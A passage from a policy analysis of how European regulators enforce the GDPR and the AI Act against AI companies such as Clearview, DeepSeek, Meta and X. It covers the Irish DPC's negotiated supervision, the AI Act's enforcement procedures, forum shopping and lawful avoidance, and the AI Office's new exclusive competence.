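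Customers are the easiest for regulators to reach. The Dutch authority banned the use of Clearview in the Netherlands and warned that its customers risked "hefty fines", which it could impose on any Dutch business or public body. Governments have gone further with DeepSeek by restricting their own staff. Belgium, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic barred it from government work in 2025, and the Danish parliament removed it from work devices. In October 2026 China protested against an American ban on the use of DeepSeek by federal agencies (Ψαράκη, 2026, *Κίνα κατά ΗΠΑ για την απαγόρευση του DeepSeek στις ομοσπονδιακές υπηρεσίες*). The DeepSeek bans rest mainly on fears of espionage, and they do not protect private users.

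Italy's competition authority got further with DeepSeek than the Garante did. It had objected that DeepSeek did not warn users enough about false answers. In December 2025, it accepted binding commitments from the company and closed the case without a fine. DeepSeek also agreed to launch an Italian version of its chatbot, its first for a single country, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026). A year earlier, the company had told the Garante that it had no plans to enter the Italian market. The commitments did not lift the privacy ban, which was still in force in March 2026.

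After the Court of Rome published its reasons in the OpenAI case that May, *Establish, Then Escape* reported that a dozen European authorities were still investigating DeepSeek in parallel. No final decision from those inquiries has become known since.

### When staying away pays

A company with no EU establishment can be fined by as many as thirty national regulators, and the fines can add up, but none of the regulators can easily collect. Clearview lost by default in four countries and has still paid nothing. A company that establishes itself in the EU has one supervisor, which can reach the assets it holds there. The DPC's collection record shows that established companies don't pay quickly either, but one that loses its appeal in Ireland will have to pay.

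Clearview benefits from staying out of Europe because it needs European faces but not European customers. Its clients are mainly police forces elsewhere, and a European office would give four authorities assets to seize. CPO Magazine describes the unpaid fines as an ever-growing barrier to setting up in the EU. That barrier penalizes a company that wants to expand into Europe, but it gives a company that doesn't another reason to stay away.

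A company that earns money from Europeans through subscriptions, advertising or business contracts benefits from establishing itself in the EU. It needs staff and bank accounts in Europe, and clients who will not risk buying from a banned supplier. OpenAI, which changed ChatGPT within weeks of the Italian ban, was in this position. Having a single supervisor is valuable to such a company, and it would have to accept the drawbacks of holding assets in Europe anyway.

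DeepSeek falls in between. Its chatbot is free, and most of its growth has come from outside the West. Microsoft researchers estimated its market share at 89% in China and 43% in Russia, but found little use in Europe and North America. Regulators may have contributed to the low Western figures, though Western users also have many other chatbots to choose from. A company loses little by ignoring European authorities while Europe remains a small market for it.

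If Europe became important to DeepSeek, the company could enter the market more cheaply than Clearview, whose fines are final decisions that a new lead authority could not take over. DeepSeek faces mostly unfinished inquiries, which on the Court of Rome's reasoning would pass to the lead authority in the country where it opened its first EU office.

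## Meta AI and Grok under the Irish authority

Unlike Clearview and DeepSeek, Meta and X could not stay out of regulators' reach, because both already ran their European services from Dublin when they began training AI models on their users' posts. The DPC was therefore the lead authority for both. It fined Meta in the advertising case after investigating for years, but it has mostly negotiated over AI. Since 2024 it has persuaded Meta to postpone its training for almost a year and has taken X to court, without fining either company over AI.

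### Meta's pause

In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it planned to train its large language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram across Europe. The DPC raised concerns and asked Meta to wait. On 14 June it announced in *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024) that Meta had agreed. Meta was also under pressure from noyb, which had filed complaints with eleven national authorities eight days earlier. But only the DPC, as lead authority, could deal with Meta for the whole of Europe. Any other authority would have needed the urgent procedure that Norway used in 2023.

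The timing mattered because training is hard to undo. A model learns by adjusting billions of internal numbers based on its training data, and nobody can simply take out one person's posts afterward. The reliable way to remove their influence is to retrain the model without them. Meta paused its planned training before it began, whereas the Garante, though quick, confronted OpenAI four months after ChatGPT's launch, when the models already existed.

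### A question for the EDPB

The DPC used the pause to consult the other authorities. On 4 September 2024 it asked the EDPB for an opinion under Article 64(2) of the GDPR, which lets an authority put a question of general importance to the whole Board. Such an opinion does not settle a dispute about a particular company. According to the National Law Review's *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Processing of Personal Data* (2024), the DPC's questions included when a model counts as anonymous and whether a company can rely on legitimate interests to train one. The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December.

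The EDPB answered that legitimate interests can be a valid basis if the company passes a three-step test. First, the company needs a lawful and clearly stated interest. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* gives the Board's examples of a conversational assistant and better cybersecurity. Second, the use of personal data must be strictly necessary for that interest, so a company that could build the same model with less personal data fails this step. Third, the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

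The last step is the difficult one for a social network because it depends partly on what people can reasonably expect. The EDPB told authorities to consider, for instance, whether the data was publicly available, which favors Meta because it planned to use only public posts. But someone who wrote about a divorce on Facebook in 2011 is unlikely to have expected the post to train a chatbot. A company can improve its position with safeguards, such as removing names from the data or letting people opt out.

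The EDPB also considered models that a company has trained unlawfully. Authorities may impose fines or temporary limits, or order the erasure of unlawfully processed data, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. But if the company has made the model truly anonymous, the unlawful training should not make its later use unlawful. A company that trains a model unlawfully may therefore be able to keep it, though it can still be fined.

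Every authority now had the same test, and the DPC would apply it to Meta. In the advertising case, the EDPB had overruled the DPC's finished draft decision after more than three years of investigation. This time, the DPC referred the general question to the EDPB early and kept the decision on Meta for itself.

### What changed before training resumed

Meta sent the DPC revised plans in February 2025. After hearing from the other authorities, the DPC made further recommendations, and Meta started training on 27 May, 347 days after the DPC had announced the pause. The *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists what Meta changed. Meta notified users individually in both 2024 and 2025 and gave them longer to react. It made the objection form easier to use and available inside the apps and in every European country. It also removed identifying details from the data, filtered both the training data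 and the model's output, and updated its risk assessments.

Meta's plan in May 2025 was basically the one it had proposed in March 2024. It would train on adults' public posts, relying on its legitimate interests rather than consent, and would include users unless they opted out. The DPC's recommendations made opting out much easier and probably reduced the amount of personal data that reached the model. But the Cross-Border Data Forum overstates the change when it concludes that Meta resumed under conditions that "bore little resemblance to its original proposal".

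The DPC also required Meta to report on how well the safeguards worked. In May 2025 it expected this report in October, but according to its 2025 annual report, published in June 2026, Meta's report was due once the company had completed a training run with European data. LinkedIn, which began training on its members' data in November 2025 after similar talks, had to report within five months of starting. More than 18 months after Meta resumed, there is no public evidence that the DPC has received Meta's report.

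### Approval, or no objection?

Some of the press took the DPC's statement as permission, as in Agence Europe's *DPC approves use of users’ public personal data for Meta AI training*. A commentary from ICLE, an American law and economics research center, more cautiously took it to imply that the DPC did not object. The DPC says it has neither approved the training nor found it compliant. This is its general policy, and Mason Hayes & Curran's *Headlines from the DPC's Annual Report 2024* quotes the DPC's warning that early talks give no company "carte blanche or advance approval".

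Three German challenges tested how much influence that statement had. The consumer advice center of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction, which the court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training began. After the brief review that urgent proceedings allow, it found that Meta could rely on legitimate interests because the posts were already public, no less intrusive method would have worked as well, and users could object or make their posts private. The judges said their view matched the DPC's, although the DPC denies having found the training compliant.

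The Hamburg authority had sent Meta a hearing letter, the first step toward an urgent ban for Germany. It dropped the plan within days of the judgment, saying a separate German procedure was the wrong way to settle a disagreement among European authorities that were going to evaluate Meta's measures anyway. In August a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected a Dutch foundation's application for lack of urgency.

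Nobody stopped the training or gave a final answer on whether it was lawful. Because the DPC had issued no draft decision, the other authorities had nothing they could formally object to. If the DPC tolerated the AI training because of a mistake like the one in its advertising draft, the ordinary procedure offers no way to correct that mistake.

### X and the High Court

X had already started using public posts by its European users to train Grok, the family of AI models that its sister company xAI develops. This use ran from 7 May to 1 August 2024. According to The Journal's *Dispute between X and data watchdog over using personal data* (2024), the DPC claimed that X had refused its requests to stop or to delay Grok's next version.

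On 8 August the DPC used a power under Irish law to ask the Irish High Court for urgent orders against X. No lead authority had done this before, according to *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). X called the orders "draconian" and denied breaking the law. But Ms Justice Leonie Reynolds accepted that the matter was urgent, because X had taken months to introduce protective measures that it seemed to regard as necessary. X agreed that day to suspend its use of the data. On 4 September it made the undertaking permanent and the judge struck out the case.

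X promised to delete the posts it had processed in those twelve weeks, and its lawyer told the court that it had already done so. Accounts of this outcome, including the Cross-Border Data Forum's, tend to describe it as a permanent halt to the training, but the reported terms do not cover later posts or any model that had already learned from the deleted ones. The judge thought X had used the data for the first version of Grok, and X probably kept whatever its model had learned from it.

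The case also ended without a ruling on whether X had broken the GDPR. Seven months later, in April 2025, the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used European users' public posts to train Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2025). The inquiry covers only the training data that X's Irish company controlled. At the end of 2025 the DPC was still gathering information. No decision is known almost 20 months after the inquiry opened, which is longer than the 15-month limit that will normally apply to future investigations.

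### Sexualized images and five regulators

At the turn of 2026, reporters found that people could use the Grok account on X to make sexualized images of real people, including children. On 17 February the DPC announced a second inquiry into X (Data Protection Commission, 2026). It will examine whether X had a legal basis for using the data of the people in the images, followed the GDPR's basic principles and built data protection into the product. It will also examine whether X carried out an impact assessment, which the law requires before a company begins a high-risk use of personal data. No decision is known nine and a half months later.

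Other authorities had acted before the Irish authority. The date of the Commission's investigation fits the account in the Law Society Gazette's *DPC launches probe into X’s Grok images* (2026).

| Authority | Law | Step | Date in 2026 | Days after Ofcom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the British communications regulator | Online Safety Act | Investigation of X | 12 January | 0 |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Investigation of X | 26 January | 14 |
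| Paris public prosecutor | Criminal law | Search of X's Paris offices | 3 February | 22 |
| Information Commissioner's Office, United Kingdom | British data protection law | Investigation of X and xAI | 3 February | 22 |
| DPC | GDPR | Inquiry into X | 17 February | 36 |

The Paris case began in 2025 over X's algorithms, and prosecutors later extended it to Grok, so the search was not their first step. The fairest comparison for the DPC is with the British Information Commissioner, who enforces a nearly identical law and opened a case two weeks sooner. That difference is small, and the DPC says it had been in contact with X since the first reports. Opening a case is also easier than completing one, and a regulator that starts five weeks late can still finish first.

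The table is more useful for showing who could act. A British regulator, a French prosecutor and the Commission could use their own powers over X without waiting for the DPC. The other EU data protection authorities could only take urgent measures in their own territory or wait, because a general GDPR inquiry into X belonged to the DPC. *X faces formal Irish data-protection probe over Grok's sexualized images* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2026) notes that the European debate had centered on the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The delay in the GDPR case did less harm because other laws, with other enforcers, applied to the same images. AI training on personal data has no such backup, since the GDPR is the main law that governs it.

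### Supervision in place of fines

The talks with Meta are part of a much larger routine. In September 2026 the DPC published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), its own account of how it supervises AI. The DPC describes a voluntary "quasi-regulatory sandbox", separate from its formal inquiries, in which companies show it their plans before launch and it recommends changes. It says it dealt with about 180 AI products and services in this way from 2021 to 2025, though Commissioner Dale Sunderland gave the period as four years in the Law Society Gazette's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’* (2026). According to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, AI accounts for a quarter of the DPC's engagement with companies, and 79% of that concerns generative AI.

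The 180 interventions differ greatly in weight. LinkedIn reduced the amount of personal data it planned to train on, limited it to a shorter period, and added filters to exclude sensitive material such as trade union content. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can book a table or compare flight prices for a user, the DPC asked for a technical demonstration of its safeguards and then obtained clearer warnings to users. Etsy, an online marketplace, added a link to a help page and stated how long it keeps transcripts from its customer-service chatbot. The DPC even lists DeepSeek, which has no establishment in Ireland, as a supervised company (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

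Sunderland said that companies had accepted most of the recommendations, and that when X did not, the DPC went to court. The DPC's supporters can point to the speed of the results. Meta paused about three months after it disclosed its plans, and X gave its permanent undertaking less than a month after the DPC sued, while the advertising case took more than four years. An agreement also takes effect immediately, whereas an appeal can suspend an order, as TikTok's appeal did. Because one authority negotiates for the whole of Europe, users in Malta get the same objection form as users in Germany.

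The newest and strongest example began in November 2026, when the DPC asked X to stop training its models on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had collected. X suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays a report by POLITICO. On 4 December the DPC announced in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had planned to train models on private messages their agents could read, and had promised not to. Most of the people who wrote those messages would never have known that an agent had access to them, and a formal inquiry would have taken years to protect them.

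Critics object to what such agreements leave out. The Cross-Border Data Forum distinguishes engagement that improves particular practices from enforcement that sets a precedent and shows the rest of the market what the rules are. For example, the DPC declared in its December statement, as clearly as in any decision, that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR, but it did not name the companies or publish their commitments. Users therefore cannot find out whether a particular company made the commitment, and a researcher who caught a company breaking it could not prove the breach.

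The agreements have not obviously deterred X either. In 2024 it promised to delete one set of data, and in 2026 the DPC was objecting to how it had gathered another, which POLITICO reported X had already used for training. X had paid no fine over Grok between the two disputes. Its case proves little about the other firms on the DPC's list, and X may be unusually willing to fight regulators. But a regulator most needs a credible threat against such a company, and in 28 months the DPC had not reached a decision that X would have to fear.

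This kind of supervision is attractive to a company choosing where to put its European office, even if the regulator is strict. The company learns of objections before launch, negotiates in private and can usually avoid a fine by agreeing to changes. Whether that amounts to leniency depends on how much the DPC could have obtained by other means. The most it could have demanded of Meta was probably consent, which would have drastically shrunk the training data. The EDPB's opinion did not require consent, and the Cologne court did not think the law required it either, so it is unproven that the DPC was lenient with Meta.

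The DPC's inquiry into Grok's training could settle whether legitimate interests cover training on public posts. If the DPC reaches a draft decision on this question, Hamburg could raise the objections it dropped in 2025, and the EDPB would make the final decision among regulators. The outcome would probably also affect Meta and LinkedIn, which train on their own users' data.

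## Whether a company can choose its supervisor under the AI Act

Meta and X run their European services from Dublin, so the Irish authority leads general GDPR inquiries into how they train AI models. The AI Act gives no national authority the lead over a company, and the location of a company's European office has very little effect on who may investigate its products. Companies can still choose who certifies some of their systems, whose advice they seek before launch and how they classify what they sell, and each of these choices leaves some room for arbitrage.

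### Who supervises what

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, once they are on the market. These authorities can demand documents, test a system and fine its provider, meaning the company that developed it or sells it under its own name. Every member state must also have a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organizations that certify certain systems before sale.

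In some fields, a specialized authority is the supervisor. The national financial supervisor normally checks a bank's own AI system for deciding on loans. For high-risk systems that police forces and border agencies use, each country must choose its data protection authority or another body with equivalent guarantees of independence. The Commission's AI Office, which is responsible for general-purpose models, also supervises most systems that a provider builds on its own model, and those that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

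A start-up that builds recruitment software on a model licensed from another company answers for that software to the national authorities of the countries where it is on sale or in use. The provider must also normally report a serious incident to the authority of the country where the incident happened.

### Which duties apply now

The Act's duties start on different dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the most demanding ones.

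| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; deadline for countries to designate authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, and the procedure for banning a risky system |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material |
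| 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | High-risk duties for systems in listed fields, such as recruitment, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

High-risk duties include managing risks, using suitable training data, keeping technical documentation and letting people oversee the system. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, Europe's standards organizations missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of the high-risk standards only that October. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) objects that the amendment only gave Brussels more time and left the Act's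 excessive demands in place.

The delay also lets companies avoid the high-risk duties by launching before they start. A high-risk system already on the market by then does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. Selling one unit before the date protects later units of the same type. A company that launches recruitment software in November 2027 could sell it for years without meeting the duties, while a competitor that launches a month later must meet them all. Software that needs frequent redesign will lose this protection fairly soon, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

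### A recruitment tool in three countries

Suppose a Finnish company develops a tool that ranks job applicants, and employers in Belgium and Austria start using it in January 2028. The tool is high-risk and too new for the exemption. A Belgian trade union then reports that the tool marks down women who have taken parental leave.

Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 79* page, the Belgian market surveillance authority may evaluate the tool without Finland's permission if it has "sufficient reason" to think the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. It must work with the Belgian bodies that protect fundamental rights. It can demand the company's documents, and the source code if tests prove insufficient.

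On 6 March 2028 the authority concludes that the tool breaks the Act.

| Step | Time limit | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The Belgian authority evaluates the tool | None | Until 6 March 2028 |
| The company corrects or withdraws the tool | As the authority decides, at most 15 working days | 27 March |
| The authority provisionally bans the tool in Belgium and notifies the Commission and the other countries | "Without undue delay" | 29 March |
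| Another country's authority or the Commission objects | Three months from the notification | 29 June |
| The Commission rules on the ban | Six months from the notification | 29 September |
| The other countries restrict the tool, or Belgium lifts its ban | "Without undue delay" | October |

The company can stop the process in March by correcting the tool, but it must then do so throughout the Union, so Austrian applicants benefit as well. If it does too little, the Belgian authority imposes the ban and states which of four grounds applies. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, these are a prohibited practice, a breach of the high-risk requirements, a flaw in the technical standards and a breach of the transparency rules.

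If nobody objects by 29 June, the ban counts as justified and the Finnish and Austrian authorities must also act against the tool. If the Finnish authority objects, Article 81 requires the Commission to consult the Belgian authority and the company and then decide. If the Commission finds the ban justified, every member state must restrict the tool; if not, Belgium must withdraw the ban (ai-act-law.eu). The procedure does not suspend the ban in the meantime, but the company can challenge it in a Belgian court.

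The deadlines are shorter for prohibited practices. If the tool also guessed applicants' emotions from video interviews, which the Act bans in the workplace, other countries would have 30 days to object and the Commission would have 60 days to rule.

### Why a friendly home authority helps less

In this example, the Commission rules 207 days after the Belgian finding. The Instagram case took far longer, but the two periods are not directly comparable, because the AI Act, like the GDPR, sets no deadline for the investigation that precedes such a finding.

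Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, Belgium would have had to wait for Finland's draft. Under Article 79, the Belgian and Austrian authorities can each open a case, so a slow Finnish authority holds up only its own work. A lead authority's lenient GDPR draft binds the other authorities if they don't object, whereas under Article 79 a Belgian ban spreads if they don't object. A Finnish authority that wanted to protect its local company would therefore have to object openly, and its objection would lead only to a ruling from Brussels.

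Zhou expects the GDPR's problems to recur because both laws rely heavily on national authorities. That seems right for differences in staff and expertise, but less so for forum selection, which under the GDPR depended on other authorities having to stand aside.

Without a lead authority, each of 27 market surveillance authorities may hope that another will take on an expensive evaluation, whereas the DPC could not claim that Instagram was another regulator's responsibility. The Act lets authorities run joint investigations with support from the AI Office but does not specify who must start one. A small authority may also hesitate to ban a product that larger neighbors tolerate. No authority is known to have imposed an Article 79 ban so far, so the procedure's advantages are untested.

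### Choosing a certifier

Providers of most high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, check the systems against the Act's requirements themselves and need no outside certificate. The main exceptions are AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices, and biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied the official standards. These need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that a national authority has approved.

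A provider may choose any notified body in the Union to certify its system, and the certificate is valid in all member states. A Greek maker of face-recognition software could use a certifier in Slovakia. Certifiers earn their fees from the companies they assess, so a reputation for leniency can bring in business. This choice of certifier is the closest the Act comes to forum selection, but the certifier is private and the company does not have to move its office.

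Medical devices show what can go wrong. In 2012, reporters from the BMJ and The Daily Telegraph found European certifiers prepared to approve a fictitious hip implant. The reporters had modeled it on a real one that its maker had recalled because too many patients needed a second operation. The EU then tightened its control of certifiers, notably by sending experts from other countries and the Commission to help assess them. Many certifiers left the field, and manufacturers complained of long queues.

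The AI Act includes several protections against companies shopping for a lenient certifier. The Commission and other member states can object when a country approves a new certifier, which the Act calls a notified body. A provider must declare that it has not filed the same application with another certifier, and certifiers must tell each other about refusals. These rules prevent a company from applying to several certifiers at once, but it can still start with the one with the most lenient reputation.

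The 2026 amendment adds a temporary risk by letting certifiers that already assess other regulated products, such as lifts or toys, assess the AI in those products before getting approval under the AI Act. This applies only if earlier checks covered the certifiers' independence and competence, and they must apply for approval by 28 January 2028. Few companies are likely to need this option, because the duties for AI in products start only in August 2028.

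A certificate from a lenient notified body is also less useful to a provider than a lenient lead authority. It lets the product onto the market, but any market surveillance authority can still evaluate the product and ban it. For systems under the AI Office's supervision, the Commission assigns certification to notified bodies, which leaves the provider little opportunity to choose a lenient one.

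### Choosing a sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a product under an authority's supervision before launch. Every member state must have an AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year after the original deadline, though several countries may share one. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that if national sandboxes interpret the Act differently, developers might "play sandbox arbitrage".

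Governments have a reason to compete for these companies. Ahern notes that countries open sandboxes early partly to attract AI businesses, and cites finance studies that link new sandboxes to more venture investment. That link is a correlation, and countries that open sandboxes may already be friendlier to start-ups in other ways.

Companies gain only a limited advantage from a sandbox. According to Ahern, a sandbox cannot relax the law for its participants, and completing one creates no presumption that a system complies. Some companies may stay away for fear of exposing trade secrets. The main benefit is that participants are protected from fines under the Act if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. An accommodating authority could make that protection quite generous, but it could not stop an authority elsewhere from finding the finished product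 dangerous.

Ahern's warning is a forecast based on the countries' preparations in June 2025. The Commission has to adopt common rules for running the sandboxes, and the 2026 amendment widened those rules to cover governance and the role of data protection authorities. If the rules are detailed, developers would gain less by choosing one country's sandbox over another's. The AI Office may also open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises.

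### Deciding that a system is not high-risk

A provider can avoid the high-risk duties without choosing its supervisor. If its system belongs to a listed field such as recruitment but poses no significant risk, the provider may classify it as not high-risk. The Act allows this for systems that do a narrow or preparatory task or improve work that a person has already finished. A program that converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify, but one that profiles applicants, meaning it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, never does.

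The provider makes this judgment itself, records its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment reduced the information the provider must register. An authority can ask for the written assessment, but it first has to notice the system among many others.

Article 80 lets authorities correct a wrong classification. If the Finnish company had described its ranking tool as a simple sorting aid, the Belgian authority could have evaluated that claim, declared the tool high-risk and set a deadline for compliance. If the company did not comply, the same sequence of ban, objections and Commission ruling would follow. The company would face a fine if it had misclassified the tool to avoid the rules.

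A wrong classification costs a company nothing until an authority checks it, and how many checks take place depends on national staff and priorities.

### The representative's address

From December 2027, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorized representative in the EU before it supplies a high-risk system there. The provider can choose the representative's country. A Canadian company could appoint a firm in Malta even if all its customers are in Germany.

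The choice of the representative's country has little effect on supervision. The representative keeps the system's documents available and answers authorities' questions, but the German authority can still ban the system in Germany. For systems under the AI Office, the authority in the representative's country receives copies of information requests and reports of serious incidents but does not control the case. Having a representative in Malta does not give the provider a lead authority, just as DeepSeek's representative in Vienna does not give it one under the GDPR.

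The AI Act gives authorities more enforcement options than the GDPR gave them against Clearview. The Act counts the representative, the importer, the distributor and the business that uses the system as "operators". An authority can therefore issue orders to companies in Europe, and can fine a representative for neglecting its own duties. It still could not make a firm in Malta pay the Canadian company's fine. But a provider that needs European business customers will find it hard to ignore a ban that those customers must obey.

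### Countries without an authority

All of this assumes that the Belgian authority exists and has enough staff. Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points included 8 of the 27 countries, according to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. By 17 June, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine countries had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, twelve had partly done so, and six had designated neither.

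Denmark still had no supervisor when the transparency rules took effect in August 2026. The government had introduced a bill, but it lapsed with the March election, as B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports. Johan Busse, who chairs the Danish Data Ethics Council, pointed out that a citizen who found an unlabeled deepfake had no real way to complain. An industry association also objected, because companies had to obey the new rules without an authority to advise them.

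*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, describes a vast number of authorities in each member state and warns of fragmentation. The count probably includes the many existing inspectorates for products such as toys and machines, which may have little experience with AI. A country can therefore list dozens of authorities and still have none ready to examine a chatbot. CMS also describes a German draft law that would make the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy, the country's main AI authority.

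The Law Society Gazette reported in May 2026 that Ireland had spread the work across 13 competent authorities, four notifying authorities and nine bodies for fundamental rights, with a new Irish AI Office to coordinate them. That office, which is separate from the Commission's, had a skeleton staff and was still looking for a chief executive. Legislation to give the regulators their powers was in preparation. The DPC will be one of the market surveillance authorities, but Commissioner Dale Sunderland said that its GDPR role remained its top priority and that it needed more staff and technical expertise.

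The Irish office also has the objective of promoting AI innovation in Ireland. Any conflict between that objective and its supervisory role matters less than it would under the GDPR, since the French or Dutch authorities can still act in their own markets.

The Act requires countries to give their authorities adequate resources and to report on those resources to the European Commission, but no known figures allow a comparison of staff and budgets. Member states also write their own penalty rules within the EU's maximum amounts, so the same breach could cost a company more in one country than in another. The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a country that fails to designate an authority, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. Such procedures usually take years.

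Because of the gaps in enforcement, a company can avoid supervision more easily by choosing where to sell than by choosing where to put its headquarters. Moving its headquarters to Copenhagen in August 2026 would not have protected it from an authority in another country where it sold its product. Selling only in countries without a working supervisor would have protected it, at least until those countries had one. This strategy suits a small company with a dubious product better than a large one that wants to sell across the whole European market.

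No national authority is known to have issued a fine under the Act. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) dates the first enforcement test to October 2026, over incidents at AI laboratories. Such incidents are mainly a matter for the Commission.

### Foreign providers and lawful avoidance

The Act covers any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems when the systems' output is used in the EU, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If a recruitment agency in Texas ranks applicants with its own software and sends the ranking to an employer in Milan, the Act applies to the agency.

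Companies may therefore look for gaps in the rules themselves. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this behavior "avoision": it complies with the letter of the law, defeats its purpose and saves the company money. They sort it by what the company is trying to avoid:

- **Scope.** The company arranges its product or its link to the EU market so that the Act does not apply at all.
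- **Exemptions.** The company fits its product into an exception, such as those for scientific research or open-source software. As a precedent they cite Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exception to the international whaling rules.
- **Categories.** The company accepts that the Act applies but aims for a category with lighter duties, for example by keeping a system out of the high-risk class.

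One of their examples of avoiding the Act's scope is the "human veneer". The Act defines an AI system as "machine-based" and operating with some autonomy. A company could place a person between the software and the outcome, then argue that the software only gives advice and has no autonomy. The danger to the public may barely change, because people tend to rely too much on advice from AI.

The veneer probably wouldn't take a system outside the Act altogether. The Act's definition of an AI system expressly includes systems that produce recommendations, and a ranking of job applicants is a recommendation whether or not a manager reads it first. A company would have a better chance of arguing that its system belongs in a less regulated category, since the Act allows lighter treatment for preparatory tasks. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there is little documented avoidance of the Act so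 far, and they draw their examples mostly from other areas of law. Their list is most useful as a guide to what authorities should check. An authority with more technical staff could see through a veneer more easily.

### Do strict rules drive developers abroad?

Opponents of the Act often warn that strict rules will push AI developers out of Europe. In May 2023 the head of OpenAI said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the remark in an account of how the industry resists regulation. OpenAI stayed and now serves Europeans through its Irish subsidiary.

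Leaving the Union would not have freed the company from the Act. A developer that moves from Berlin to London must still meet the Act's requirements when it serves German customers, and it will need a representative in the Union if its system is high-risk. The Act mostly exempts research and testing before launch, so moving researchers abroad does little to reduce a laboratory's obligations under it.

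Abiri goes further, arguing that investment flows toward regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. Much of the research behind this argument concerns environmental rules, which one review found to have generally small effects on competitiveness. AI may differ, since a developer can launch software in one country and hold it back in another far more easily than a manufacturer can move a factory. Rules also have to be clear to reduce uncertainty, and most of the standards for high-risk systems are still unfinished.

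Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 per system and add up to 17% to development costs. An American company can launch at home and put off Europe until the expense is worthwhile, while a small European company whose first customers are local has to pay at the start. Later launches and fewer products in Europe are therefore more plausible than an exodus of developers, but nobody can measure the effect of the high-risk duties until they apply.

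Lawmakers cited complaints about the regulatory burden among their reasons for the 2026 amendment, which postponed the high-risk duties for recruitment tools by 16 months in all 27 EU countries. A company could not have gained that much relief by choosing its supervisor.

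## The AI Office and the Commission as central enforcers

The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also moved some of the most widely used AI products from national supervision to the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Office alone has enforced the AI Act against the companies that make these products, wherever in the Union those companies are headquartered. The Act defines the Office as a function of the European Commission and treats a reference to one as a reference to the other, so the EU's political executive now supervises these companies.

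### What the amendment moved

The Commission was already the only supervisor of general-purpose models. AI systems, the products that people actually use, are a separate matter. The Act's original Article 75 let the Office supervise a system if one provider had developed both the system and the model under it, but it did not make this power exclusive. The annotated *Article 75* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the old wording beside the new. The European Parliament and Council have now made the Office "exclusively competent" for two groups of systems:

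- systems built on a general-purpose model, if the same provider developed both, or if the two providers belong to the same undertaking (roughly, a group of companies under common control);
- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that are one themselves. The Digital Services Act (DSA) reserves this label for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

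Four kinds of system in the first group stay with national authorities:

- AI related to products under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices, toys and lifts;
- high-risk AI for critical infrastructure, such as safety controls for road traffic or the water supply;
- systems that police forces, border agencies or financial institutions provide, where the Act already gives them a specialized supervisor;
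- high-risk systems for the administration of justice.

Lawmakers justified the exceptions mainly by pointing to existing sectoral supervision. The last exception covers only court systems, which stay under national supervision. No exception covers systems meant to influence elections, which the Act lists under the same heading as court systems.

Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the Commission's proposal to 19 November 2025. The amendment entered into force just over eight months later, on 27 July 2026, six days before the Office's new role began. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records a vote of 423 to 57 in favour, with 174 abstentions.

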